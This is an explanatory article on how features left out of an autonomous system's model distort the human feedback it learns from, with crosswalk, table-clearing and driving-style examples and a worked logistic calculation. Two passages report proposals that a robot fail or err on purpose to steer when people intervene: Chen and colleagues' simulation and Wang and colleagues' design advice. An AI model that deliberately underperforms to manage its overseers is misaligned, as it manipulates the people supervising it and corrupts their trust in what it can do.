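# Unstated human preferences: how features left out of an autonomous system's model shape the feedback people give it

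## Objectives, features and human feedback

Autonomous systems such as delivery robots and self-driving cars choose their actions using a model that includes only some of the facts about a situation. The people who approve, correct or rate those actions usually notice more. A supervisor may press the same "no" button one day because of a blind corner and the next because a movement looks unsafe, without saying why. Such unstated preferences are a problem in robotics and machine learning because the system learns from the button presses but has no access to the reasons.

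*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that delivers packages to offices on a university campus. The robot can detect crosswalks, but it must ask a human for approval or supervision before it crosses one. It considers only the number of vehicles near a crosswalk, while the supervisor may also consider visibility, the time of day and the weather. Suppose that on Monday she lets the robot cross with one car nearby. On Tuesday, again with one car nearby, she refuses because this crosswalk lies just behind a bend. She has applied the same standard both times, but the robot has recorded two identical situations with different answers. Her feedback therefore looks erratic, and the robot keeps asking for help that it may not need.

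### The model of the task and the model of the evaluator

A *feature* is a measurable aspect of a situation or behaviour that a model can take into account, such as the number of vehicles near a crosswalk or the distance to a pedestrian. An *objective* is the function of features that the system tries to maximise or minimise; researchers also call it a reward function or a cost function. It is often a weighted sum. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, write the reward of a situation $s$ as

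$$R(s) = \theta_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + \theta_k\phi_k(s),$$

where each $\phi_i$ is a feature and each $\theta_i$ its weight, and they add these rewards up along the robot's path. A feature with weight zero has no influence on the robot, and neither does a feature that is missing from the list. The difference is that new feedback can raise a zero weight, while a missing feature has no weight to raise.

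The *evaluator* is the person who gives the system feedback, who may be a supervisor, user, bystander or paid annotator. *Feedback* is any signal, including silence, by which she judges or changes the system's behaviour. She can approve or disapprove when the campus robot asks before acting, and override it when it acts under supervision. Other systems learn from demonstrations, corrections, ratings, or comparisons between two behaviours. A *feedback model* is the system's account of how feedback depends on features.

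Basich and colleagues keep the feedback model separate from the task model. The task model contains the possible situations and actions, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the cost of each action. The feedback model contains the probability of each feedback signal for each situation and action, the cost to the human supervisor of getting involved, and an estimate of what she would do if she took over. Either model can be wrong while the other is right, so a robot can predict its own movement across a road well and still mispredict the supervisor's feedback. Basich and colleagues assume that the task model is good enough wherever the robot is allowed to act alone, and concentrate on distinguishing the situations in which the supervisor will agree from those in which she won't.

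In their design, the feedback model predicts the supervisor's feedback but does not change the basic costs of the task. A system that learns its objective from people also uses the feedback model to turn a "no" into a change of weights. In such a system, an *omitted feature*, one that affects the evaluator's feedback but that the system's model does not use, can distort the objective itself.

### The noisy-rational choice model

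One feedback model is widespread in psychology, economics and AI. The noisy-rational choice model, or Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value to them:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here $C$ is the set of options, $r(c)$ is the value of the behaviour that option $c$ leads to, and $\beta$ is the *rationality coefficient*. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally probable. As $\beta$ grows, the probability concentrates on the best option, and in the limit the person always picks it.

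Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this formula also applies to many kinds of feedback that do not look like choices. One can treat such feedback as a choice by asking what else the person could have done and which robot behaviour each alternative stands for.

| Feedback | Options in the model |
|---|---|
| Comparison | the two behaviours on show |
| Demonstration | every path the person could have demonstrated |
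| Physical correction | every push she could have given, each standing for the robot's path bent to fit it |
| Switching off | the robot's planned path, or standing still from this moment on |
| Reward or punishment | the robot's path, or the path she had expected |

Approval at the crosswalk fits the same pattern, as a choice between the robot crossing and staying at the kerb. If one car is nearby and the robot's current objective values crossing at 2 and staying at 1, then with $\beta = 1$ the model predicts approval with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) = 7.39/10.11$, or about 73 per cent. The probability is 95 per cent with $\beta = 3$ and 50 per cent with $\beta = 0$.

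Suppose the robot asks twenty times with one car nearby, and the supervisor approves all eleven crossings where the view is clear and refuses all nine where it is not. The robot's model omits visibility, so it represents all twenty requests as the same situation, with 55 per cent approvals. If the values 2 and 1 stay fixed, the best-fitting coefficient is $\ln(11/9)$, about 0.2, which describes somebody who answers almost at random. A model that included visibility could have predicted every answer.

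The same 55 per cent would follow from $\beta = 1$ and a difference in value of only 0.2. Such choices reveal the product of the coefficient and the difference in value without determining either factor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that nobody can estimate $\beta$ without a calibration reward, a task for which the person's values are already known. The usual model of pairwise preferences sets $\beta$ to 1.

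Researchers interpret the noise in different ways. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a person who is content with a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best, so a low $\beta$ describes a less careful chooser. Economists use the same formula under the name "logit". Train (2009), in *Logit*, divides the value of an alternative into a part that the researcher knows up to some parameters and a part that the researcher does not know and therefore treats as random, so the chooser need not make any mistakes. This interpretation suits the crosswalk much better, since the supervisor's view of the road belongs to the unknown part. But the economist Daniel McFadden proved in 1974 that the formula holds only if the unknown part follows a particular probability distribution, and visibility is not much like a random draw, because the crosswalk behind the bend is blind every day.

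The choice of $\beta$ affects how well a robot infers a person's objective. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gives the example of a robot that infers a person's objective poorly because it wrongly assumes her demonstrations are rational. The same paper reports that a noisy-rational model with a fitted $\beta$ can approximate many systematic human biases. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), a learner did very badly when it applied the standard noisy-rational model to people with some other pattern of error, such as short-sightedness, though modeling roughly the right type of error was often enough to recover much of the loss. The two findings are compatible, since the first concerns a fitted coefficient and the second a default model. A low $\beta$ can result from haste, a systematic bias or a feature missing from the model, and the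 value alone does not distinguish between these causes. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse objective than a designer could have written by hand.

### Four gaps between the model and the evaluator

The crosswalk may be a mild case, because the robot might already have the data that would explain the supervisor's answers. Basich and colleagues divide the features available from the robot's sensors and other data sources into active ones, which the model uses, and inactive ones, which it does not yet use. If the robot's map already records which crosswalks lie behind a bend, visibility is an inactive feature, and the repair is to identify it and add it to the model. Basich and colleagues tried this kind of repair in a simulated campus.

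The supervisor may know from years on campus that drivers speed along one road when the evening lectures end, but nothing on the robot measures that. Basich and colleagues concede that a system may have access to only some of the features behind a person's feedback, or to none. It may then help to add a feature that is correlated with the missing one, such as the hour of the day. This fails when the correlation does not hold. During the vacation there are no lectures, but the robot will still wait at nine in the evening.

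A feature can also be in the model while its weight remains unknown. The example in Merker and colleagues' paper is a person who teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. She keeps the cup upright and avoids collisions, but passes a laptop at varying distances, because controlling everything at once is hard. The robot represents the distance to the laptop. It cannot tell whether that distance was unimportant to her or whether her demonstrations failed to convey its importance. Merker and colleagues put this into the noisy-rational model by giving every feature a coefficient of its own, so that the probability of a path $\tau$ is

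$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big).$$

The weight $\theta_i$ represents how much she cares about the feature, and $\beta_i$ represents how consistently her demonstrations reflect it. Only their product enters the formula, so indifference ($\theta_i = 0$) and inattention ($\beta_i = 0$) produce exactly the same demonstrations. More demonstrations produced in the same way will not distinguish the two. Her demonstrations may also fail to reflect the feature through no fault of hers. If the laptop stood in a far corner throughout the lesson, she had no chance to show how close is too close.

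Merker and colleagues call such a feature *underspecified*. *Asking Smarter Questions*, a later paper by the same researchers (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), sorts a robot's features into those that the teaching covered well, those it left underspecified, and those irrelevant to the task. Both papers assume that a list of candidate features already exists, whether engineers wrote it, an algorithm learned it or a language model proposed it. Their methods find weights for the features on the list but do not detect when a feature such as visibility is missing from it.

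Sometimes the evaluator lacks information that the robot has. She may watch the crosswalk through a camera and approve the crossing, while the robot's laser scanner has detected a cyclist behind a parked van. Many models assume this does not happen. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) calls it typical to assume that the human has all the necessary information about what the robot is about to do before she acts. Basich and colleagues assume that she understands the robot's abilities well enough to stop it when she should, but admit that this may not hold in practice and suggest an extra signal for reporting that she does not know. This gap needs a different remedy from the others, because her approval of the crossing is no evidence that cyclists are unimportant, and a robot that learned to imitate it more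 faithfully would become more dangerous.

### Why designers leave features out

Basich and colleagues name three causes: the complexity of the world, a lack of information, and personal needs and preferences that nobody has told the designers about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that lawyers and economists have long known the same difficulty as incomplete contracting. A complete contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every state of the world, but real contracts do not. An agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, yet the parties do not mean it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

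The reasons contracts have gaps apply quite well to robots' objectives. People cannot think of every contingency, and a designer who tests a robot in summer may not think of snowbanks that hide the kerb. Foresight also costs money, and the company may decide not to pay for a survey of the sightlines at every crosswalk on campus. Some terms are useless in a contract because no court could verify them. Similarly, no known method can turn some considerations into a workable reward for a robot, and courtesy towards other drivers is close to being one of these. Parties to a contract also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, much as developers release a system and revise its objective afterwards.

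A less obvious reason for keeping an objective short comes from the economics of incentives. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they teach to the test, so a fixed salary can be better than a bonus for the one thing that is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. If cooperation with other drivers is hard to reward, designers may be wise to reward speed less than they could. A short objective can therefore be deliberate, since adding a measurable feature can make behaviour worse. On the whole, though, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard misspecified rewards as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

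Contracts work despite their gaps because courts and custom fill them. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from the AI safety literature, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward counts only boxes. A human worker whose contract also mentions only boxes walks around the vase. She knows that the agreement contains unwritten terms, and that she could lose money, her job, her reputation or her peace of mind if she breaks things. She also knows when other concerns override those terms. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients and time is short, nobody will blame her for breaking the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will hurt their recovery. Because the right action depends so much on the setting, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think it is as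 hopeless to program a community's norms into a machine as to write a complete contract. They want machines that can work out what the people around them would condemn.

The comparison with contracts fails in several places, some of which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out. Contracting parties bargain and may keep quiet about a contingency to protect an advantage, whereas a robot does not negotiate its reward. A contract also has to pay a human agent, who has her own interests, to serve someone else's. A machine's designer sets its goal from the start, although Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that a conflict of interest can still arise once a flawed goal is in place. Robots also have no obvious equivalent of damages, dismissal or a bad reputation. The nearest substitute the two offer is to build in a loss whenever the system predicts that people would judge an action wrongful.

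That substitute depends on the ability that the robot lacks most. The worker can infer unwritten terms from her surroundings because she grew up among people who enforce them. The 2018 paper proposes a research programme for giving machines this ability, but no working method. Language models now provide a modest part of it. Merker and colleagues use one to judge which features matter for a task, reasoning that such models contain a good deal of common sense about what people care about, but someone still has to supply the list of candidate features.

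Courts and custom also supply only the expectations that a community shares. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat learning a community's norms and learning one person's preferences as separate research problems, but an evaluator's feedback mixes the two. Custom may explain why the supervisor expects extra care at a blind corner. If she also refuses crossings after dark because she once saw an accident there, the robot can't learn that preference from an implied term.

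## What people weigh when they judge a robot or a vehicle

The supervisor at the crosswalk may press "no" because she doubts the robot can get across in time. She may believe it can but still feel uneasy as it rolls out in front of a moving car. Or she may think the crossing is safe but find it rude to make a driver brake for a delivery robot. Researchers study these judgements as trust, perceived safety and social acceptability. Any of them can lead her to give different feedback in two situations that the robot's model represents identically.

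### Trust, perceived safety and social acceptability

*Trust* is a set of expectations about what a system can do and how it will behave. In *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues say that people may expect reliability, competence, sincerity and ethical integrity. Someone can hold one of these expectations without the others. For example, they might count on a delivery robot to find the right office but expect it to block the corridor on the way. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) use a definition that adds a willingness to act on the expectation and accept being vulnerable. For a supervisor, this means letting the robot do something surprising, or not watching it at all.

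People can distrust a system even when it is certain to succeed. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), people cleared a table with a robot arm that could handle every object on it. Inexperienced participants stopped the arm from moving a wine glass because they were afraid the glass would fall and break. If the arm treated those interventions as corrections to its objective, it would learn not to move glasses.

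*Perceived safety* is a person's own judgement of how safe they are in or near a machine, whereas measured safety is based on collisions, injuries and damage. The University of Michigan reports that riders gave an automated car safety scores 8.9 to 13.8 per cent higher if they believed it to be agreeable, conscientious or emotionally stable. Whether they thought it extroverted made no difference. Seeming agreeable doesn't shorten a car's braking distance, so perceived safety seems to have differed from measured safety here. However, riders may have judged the car's personality partly by how it drove, and the scores record what riders said they felt.

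*Social acceptability* is how far people regard a behaviour as fitting for its setting. A robot that rolls between two people in conversation may arrive on time without touching anyone, but both people may still resent it. Too much caution can be unwelcome too. In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) describe several cars meeting at a four-way intersection, where conservative drivers all wait until somebody goes first or waves the others through. A car that always yields avoids a collision but gives the drivers behind it reason to complain. In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) observes that automated vehicles can seem overly cautious or rigid, which undermines trust and public acceptance.

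### Features that robots commonly lack

A robot that plans only for a short, collision-free path leaves out most of what bystanders react to. Francis and colleagues define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it does not get worse, and perhaps improves. They divide this into eight principles, which make up the fullest list of features that a designer may have omitted.

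| Principle | Examples of what people may react to |
|---|---|
| Safety | damage to walls, objects or other robots; behaviour that leads people to injure themselves |
| Comfort | closeness, speed, jittery motion, unexpected head movements |
| Legibility | whether an onlooker can tell where the robot is going |
| Politeness | cutting people off; squeezing past without an "excuse me" |
| Social competency | keeping to the side that people use locally; taking turns |
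| Understanding other agents | whether two people are talking; where a pedestrian is about to walk |
| Proactivity | whether the robot resolves a stand-off at a doorway or lift |
| Contextual appropriateness | culture, individual abilities, crowding, type of place, urgency of the task |

The last principle differs in kind from the rest. Francis and colleagues suggest that the first seven can enter the robot's objective as additional terms, while the context determines how much each term counts. In the notation of a weighted sum, the weights become functions of the context $c$:

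$$R(s, c) = \theta_1(c)\,\phi_1(s) + \dots + \theta_k(c)\,\phi_k(s)$$

A robot delivering mail in a hospital corridor should give way to people, but politeness matters less when a robot is bringing an emergency drug to a doctor. A nurse may react in opposite ways to the two robots even if they pass at the same distance and speed. If the model has no feature for urgency, the nurse's weights will appear to change from one encounter to the next.

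Context also complicates features that look easy to measure. Researchers who study personal space put the limit of the "intimate" zone at 0.45 metres and of the "personal" zone at 1.2 metres. A designer could write these numbers into the robot's objective, but people accept a robot coming closer than 1.2 metres where there is less room, such as in a lift.

Suryana interviewed experts on automated vehicles and also found that the reasons they considered relevant to a manoeuvre depended on the situation. Several reasons often applied at once, and they ranged from social norms to the details of handling the vehicle. Suryana concludes that such reasons do not behave like fixed values or separate cost terms. The experts' views on what a vehicle should respond to may differ from what passengers or cyclists would complain about.

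Engineers can count collisions and damage, but politeness often requires a human judge, and researchers commonly define comfort by how people react. The robot's own records therefore aren't enough to determine whether it was polite or comfortable to be around. Judgments also depend on who makes them. Participants at a 2022 symposium on social navigation reported that people unfamiliar with robots accepted errors less readily than robot researchers did, and that the staff who look after robots every day accepted them most readily. These reports are anecdotal, though Francis and colleagues cite studies that found similar effects of familiarity. The public may therefore judge a robot more strictly than the developers who tuned it do.

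The eight principles grew out of discussions at the same symposium. They reflect what specialists consider important and don't show, for example, how often bystanders object to jitter rather than speed. They are useful as a list of candidate features, but the weights have to come from feedback.

### What a bare complaint reveals

Bystanders give much of their feedback without explaining it. Luo, Zhang and Zavlanos (2020), in *Socially-Aware Robot Planning via Bandit Human Feedback*, study an extreme version, in which each person either complains about the robot's path or does not. Engineers call this *bandit feedback* because the robot learns only how people responded to the behaviour it tried, and nothing about the alternatives. A person may complain because the robot came too close, blocked her view or got in the way of her work. The robot cannot tell from the complaint which of these was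 the reason, or even where she is.

Luo and colleagues make no attempt to recover the reason. Their planner takes the current path $x$, shifts it slightly in a random direction $u$ and then in the opposite direction, and counts the complaints $h$ about each version. From the difference it estimates which way to move:

$$\nabla h(x) \approx \frac{n}{2\delta}\,\big[h(x + \delta u) - h(x - \delta u)\big]\,u$$

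Here $n$ is the number of coordinates that describe the path and $\delta$ is the size of the shift. A separate motion planner adjusts each version so that the robot can follow it without hitting obstacles. If one version draws five complaints and the other three, the path moves towards the second. If both draw four, the difference is zero and doesn't indicate which way to move the path, even though four people dislike each version and may have different reasons.

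Luo and colleagues tested the planner only in simulation. They placed between 20 and 60 simulated people in a square area, each with an invisible circle around her position, and each person complained whenever the path crossed her circle. With 60 people, the planner needed 18.3 rounds of adjustment on average, and in 5 of 20 trials it found no complaint-free path within 50 rounds. When the simulated people also indicated which part of the path bothered them, the average fell to 8.7 rounds and only one trial failed. With 20 people, this extra information did not reduce the number of rounds (3.3 with it, 2.4 without), presumably because almost any small detour was good enough.

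Knowing where the problem lay thus saved more than half the effort in the crowded case, even though nobody gave a reason. But every complaint in the simulation had the same cause, which made the task easier. Real people would object for a mix of reasons. A detour that gives one person more space may take the robot across another's line of sight, and both objections reach the planner as the same signal. Even if the planner finds a path that nobody currently objects to, it has no information about why the path is acceptable. Once people move to other desks, it has to collect feedback again, starting from the old path.

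### Why people intervene and why they stay silent

Whether a person steps in also depends on what she expects to happen next. Chen and colleagues turned this into a feedback model for the table-clearing task. They collected data online from 222 people, who watched videos of the arm reaching for plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time, they chose whether to let the arm continue or to pick up the object themselves, and they rated their trust from 1 to 7. The person and the arm scored as a team, earning 1 point if the arm cleared a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. They lost nothing for a dropped bottle, 4 points for a dropped can and 9 for a broken glass. If the person intervened, they scored zero for that object.

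In the model, trust $\theta$ determines the person's belief $b$ that the arm will succeed with the object, and the belief determines the probability that she lets it continue:

$$b = S(\gamma\theta + \eta), \qquad P(\text{continue}) = S\big(b\,r_{\text{success}} + (1-b)\,r_{\text{failure}}\big), \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The numbers $\gamma$ and $\eta$ are fitted separately for each type of object. The second formula is the noisy-rational choice model with a rationality coefficient of 1 and two options, one of them worth zero.

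Suppose a person gives the arm a 90 per cent chance of success with the glass. Letting it continue is worth $0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 9 = 1.8$ to her, and there is an 86 per cent probability that she does so. If she gives it a 50 per cent chance, the value is $-3$ and the probability drops to 5 per cent. For a bottle, the same loss of confidence lowers the probability only from 71 to 62 per cent. Her dislike of broken glass stays the same as her confidence falls. A learner whose feedback model leaves out her belief, which may be false, has to attribute the difference to a change in what she wants.

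The data support the model only modestly. It fitted better than a version without trust (a log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4), but it also used two coefficients for each type of object, while the simpler version used one. Chen and colleagues note that people varied widely.

The experiment that followed is more persuasive. It compared two versions of the arm, neither of which ever dropped anything. One used the trust model when planning and began with the bottles, leaving the glass until last. The other ignored trust and started with the glass because it was worth the most. The 201 online participants, who again watched videos, intervened 54 per cent less often on the can and 31 per cent less often on the glass when the arm used the trust model. With a real arm and ten participants for each version, the trust model eliminated interventions on the can and reduced those on the glass by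 71 per cent. Both versions were equally good at lifting glasses, so the difference must have come from what participants had seen the arm do earlier. A model that includes only the object and the motion would omit this history. The laboratory percentages come from very few people, but the online participants also intervened less with the trust-aware arm.

More trust isn't always better. In a further calculation, Chen and colleagues assumed the arm would drop the glass nine times out of ten. The best plan with an over-trusting partner was then to fail on purpose with the bottles, so the partner would step in before the arm reached the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, a robot that planned this way scored slightly better than one that tried to maximise trust (−1.36 against −1.65 points). They did not test deliberate failure on people, who might well object once they found out.

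Trust also depends on things that have little to do with performance. According to Malle and colleagues, people infer a robot's abilities from its appearance. They take arms and fingers as signs that it can perceive, learn and act, and skin, eyelashes or clothes as signs that it has feelings and even a sense of right and wrong. People also assume that abilities that go together in humans go together in robots. They may expect a robot that can tutor a child to notice when the child is choking. If so, a supervisor might let a robot with hands continue where she would stop a plain box with the same skills, and her feedback would depend on the robot's appearance, which its model leaves out. Malle and colleagues doubt that a manual would correct these assumptions, partly because people won't read it.

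In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot's record changes how people correct it. Sixty participants each supervised a robot arm for 64 trials in which it placed coloured shapes into holes. They could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they chose. They believed that it was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but it followed a fixed script and everyone received the full payment. The arm was on course to succeed in 75 per cent of trials in the high-competence condition and 25 per cent in the low-competence condition. Its motion was either predictable (short and efficient), legible (exaggerated to reveal the goal early) or illegible (initially heading for the wrong goal). Each of the six combinations had ten participants.

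Wang and colleagues report that people gave a competent robot arm less leeway than an incompetent one, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. With legible motion, participants corrected the competent arm when 16 per cent of its path remained and the incompetent arm when 4 per cent remained. The gap was similar with predictable motion. Participants failed to correct 2.8 per cent of the competent arm's mistakes, against 11.3 per cent of the incompetent arm's. They also interrupted 9.8 per cent of the competent arm's successful moves, against 2.0 per cent of the incompetent arm's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Legibility had no significant effect on how well people judged whether a correction was necessary.

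These figures are inconsistent. In the low-competence condition, the arm was heading for failure in 48 of the 64 trials. If participants let 11.3 per cent of those failures pass and left nearly all of the 16 successes alone, failures should make up about a quarter of the uncorrected trials. Wang and colleagues report 4.1 per cent for this arm and 7.1 per cent for the competent one. Swapping the labels "low" and "high" gives expected shares of 3.7 and 8.5 per cent, close to what they report, so the labels may have been switched in the analysis. If so, people overlooked a good robot's mistakes and interrupted a poor robot unnecessarily, as the researchers had originally predicted. The timing results would probably reverse as well.

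The study is therefore decent evidence that a robot's competence affects how often people correct it, but the direction of the effect is unsettled. Wang and colleagues advise designers to consider having a competent robot make occasional deliberate, low-stakes mistakes to reduce unnecessary corrections. If the labels are the wrong way round, such mistakes would probably increase those corrections.

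When a person doesn't correct a robot, that is only weak evidence that they approve of what it did. Wang and colleagues note that a missed correction harms learning more than an unnecessary one, because the robot records a failure as correct behaviour, whereas an unnecessary correction still shows it a right way to do the task. They also found more missed corrections in the first half of the session than in the second. Outside a laboratory, the supervisor may not even be watching. Zahedi and colleagues' planning model assumes that a supervisor is less likely to watch the robot as her trust in it rises, and that when she does watch, she stops a surprising plan later if she trusts the robot more. These assumptions are plausible, and they imply that a lack of correction is least informative for the most trusted robot.

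### How people drive and how they want to be driven

Demonstrations seem to avoid some of these difficulties because the person shows what she wants instead of reacting to the robot. A natural plan is for an automated car to observe its owner driving for a while and then copy her style. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) asked whether people would like such a car.

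Basu and colleagues had fifteen students drive a simulated 9.6-mile route. On a later day, the students rode through parts of it as passengers in cars that used four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. Nobody told them that one of the styles was theirs, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the motion to make their own style harder to recognise. To compare styles, the researchers computed a defensiveness score from features such as the distance to the car in front, the speed in turns and where the driver began to brake.

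On average across the tasks, the participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own, but believed that the style they preferred was their own. Depending on the task, between 80 and 93 per cent chose the style they thought was closest to theirs, while 46 to 67 per cent failed to identify the style that actually was. The correlation between preferred and perceived style was 0.86, compared with 0.40 between perceived and actual style. One participant, riding in a replay of their own driving, said that the car left more room than they would have.

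The difference between preferred and actual style was significant in only two of the four tasks. In a task where they changed lanes behind a slow car, participants had driven so defensively that they preferred a slightly bolder style. The study had only 15 participants, 12 of them under 25, and the main test treated each person's choices on different tasks as separate data points. The simulator didn't move, so passengers couldn't feel the braking, which could easily affect how defensive a style they wanted.

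Context mattered more in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study. Some participants preferred a car that drove as they did, but most favoured a passive style that adapted to the traffic. These participants also misjudged how they drove. The car's style affected defensive drivers' ratings more than aggressive drivers' ratings, and anxious drivers reported feeling less relaxed and less trusting.

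A car that learns from its owner's demonstrations has data only on how she drives, but she may want something different as a passenger. A learner that applies the noisy-rational model to her driving finds the weights that explain what she does at the wheel. If she wants a larger gap when someone else is in control, more hours of her driving will not reveal it, because she is in control in every demonstration. Asking her to describe her style won't help much either, because people are bad at recognising their own. Basu and colleagues conclude that cars need other kinds of input besides demonstrations. They also noticed that a few participants judged the cars by aspects of driving that were missing from the researchers' list of features.

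## How an omitted feature alters what is learned from feedback

How much an omitted feature distorts a learned objective depends on how much the evaluator cares about that feature and how it varies with the features in the system's model. With one evaluator and two features, this distortion can be calculated by hand.

### Two routes and one missing feature

Suppose the campus supervisor looks at two delivery routes at a time and picks one. She cares about speed and visibility. Let $a = +1$ if the first route is faster and $-1$ if the second is. In the same way, $z = +1$ if the first route has the clearer view and $-1$ if the second does. The first route is worth $2a + 3z$ more to her than the second, so visibility matters more to her than speed. She follows the noisy-rational choice model with a rationality coefficient of 1, so her choice depends on the same logistic function $S$ as in the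 table-clearing model:

$$P(\text{first route}) = S(2a + 3z)$$

If the faster route also has the clearer view, its advantage is $2 + 3 = 5$ and she picks it 99.3 per cent of the time. If it has the worse view, its advantage is $2 - 3 = -1$ and she picks it 26.9 per cent of the time.

The system records speed but not visibility. It fits a single weight $w$ by assuming that she picks the faster route with probability $S(w)$. Let $q$ be the share of pairs in which the faster route is also the clearer one. With plenty of data, the fitted weight reproduces the overall rate at which she picks the faster route:

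$$P(\text{faster}) = 0.993\,q + 0.269\,(1-q), \qquad w = \ln\frac{P(\text{faster})}{1 - P(\text{faster})}$$

The true weight on speed is 2 everywhere. The table shows what the system learns in four parts of the campus.

| Where the system learns | Calculation | She picks the faster route | Learned weight on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed streets: speed and visibility unrelated | 0.5 × 0.993 + 0.5 × 0.269 | 63.1% | 0.54 |
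| Avenues: faster route clearer in 90% of pairs | 0.9 × 0.993 + 0.1 × 0.269 | 92.1% | 2.45 |
| Alleys: faster route clearer in 10% of pairs | 0.1 × 0.993 + 0.9 × 0.269 | 34.1% | −0.66 |
| Parkland: both routes equally clear | $S(2)$ | 88.1% | 2.00 |

On the mixed streets, her choices look noisy, as her answers did at the crosswalk. A model that included visibility could predict 86 per cent of them, but the system can predict at most 63 per cent.

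On the avenues, faster routes tend to have better visibility, so speed gains weight as a *proxy feature*. In the alleys, the fast routes are shortcuts around blind corners, and the system infers that she dislikes speed. The weight on speed becomes negative when the faster route is the clearer one in fewer than 32 per cent of pairs. In the parkland, both routes in every pair have equal visibility, so the system learns the correct weight for speed, and her choices reveal nothing about her concern for visibility.

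None of the four data sets looks faulty, because a single weight can reproduce the rate at which she picks the faster route, so the model fits each one perfectly. More data from the same place would only make the estimate more precise. The system can also learn the correct weight by accident. If the faster route were clearer in 84 per cent of pairs, the increase caused by the shared variation would cancel the decrease seen on the mixed streets, and the system would learn the correct weight of 2.

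### When the relation changes in deployment

After training, the system keeps basing its predictions on the place where it learned, even when the robot has moved and the supervisor's choices depend on the new place. For any move between the four places, the prediction is therefore the table's percentage for the training place, and the outcome is the percentage for the new place.

A system trained on the avenues predicts that she will pick the faster route 92 per cent of the time. She actually picks it 63 per cent of the time on the mixed streets and 34 per cent of the time in the alleys. Of the four systems, this one makes the most confident predictions about speed, yet it is wrong about two in three of her choices in the alleys.

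The reversed weight helps somewhat in the alleys, where the system learned it. A robot that prefers slow routes matches 66 per cent of her choices there, because the slower routes usually have the better view. It contradicts 63 per cent of her choices on the mixed streets and 92 per cent on the avenues.

The system trained on the mixed streets underestimates how often she will pick the faster route on the avenues and overestimates it in the alleys. The parkland system is accurate as long as the two routes offer equal views. Elsewhere it predicts that she will pick the faster route 88 per cent of the time, but she does so only 63 or 34 per cent of the time, and nothing in its training data indicates this error. Its weight on speed is still right, so correcting it only requires adding visibility. The avenue and alley systems would also need a different weight on speed.

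With speed as the only feature, the robot's choice of route depends only on the sign of the weight, so three of the four systems would always take the faster route. The size of the weight matters once the robot also considers something else. Suppose engineers have set a penalty for battery use by hand, and it is 1 unit higher on the faster route. If the routes have equal visibility, speed outweighs the battery penalty by 2 to 1 under the true weight, so the robot takes the faster route. With the weight learned from the mixed streets, it takes the slower route because 0.54 is less than 1.

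### Why unrelated features shrink the weights

The result for the mixed streets may surprise anyone who knows linear regression, where leaving out a relevant feature does not distort the other weights as long as it is unrelated to them. Suppose the supervisor rated how much better one route was, and her ratings were $2a + 3z$ plus random error. A linear regression on speed alone would then estimate

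$$b = 2 + 3\gamma, \qquad \gamma = 2q - 1,$$

where $\gamma$ describes how visibility varies with speed. This is the textbook formula for *omitted-variable bias*. It gives 4.4 on the avenues, −0.4 in the alleys and exactly 2 on the mixed streets.

Choices behave differently because the logistic curve flattens out near 0 and 100 per cent. With equal visibility, she would pick the faster route 88 per cent of the time. A clearer view raises that by only 11 points, to 99 per cent, while a worse view lowers it by 61, to 27 per cent. The effects of the good and bad views on value cancel, since 5 and −1 average to 2, but the choice rates average 63 per cent rather than 88.

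The flattening also explains why the sign reverses sooner with choices than with ratings. With ratings, the linear weight turns negative only when the faster route is the clearer one in fewer than one pair in six, compared with about one in three for choices. A rating can show that a fast, clear route is better by 5, whereas a choice shows only that it was chosen.

Statisticians usually explain the shrinkage by the scale on which a logistic model measures its weights. Like Train, Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, starts with a value made up of a known part and random noise. The value is unobserved, so its units are arbitrary, and the model fixes them by setting the variance of the noise to 3.29. Omitting a feature adds its variation to the noise, but the model still assumes a variance of 3.29, so all the weights shrink to fit that scale.

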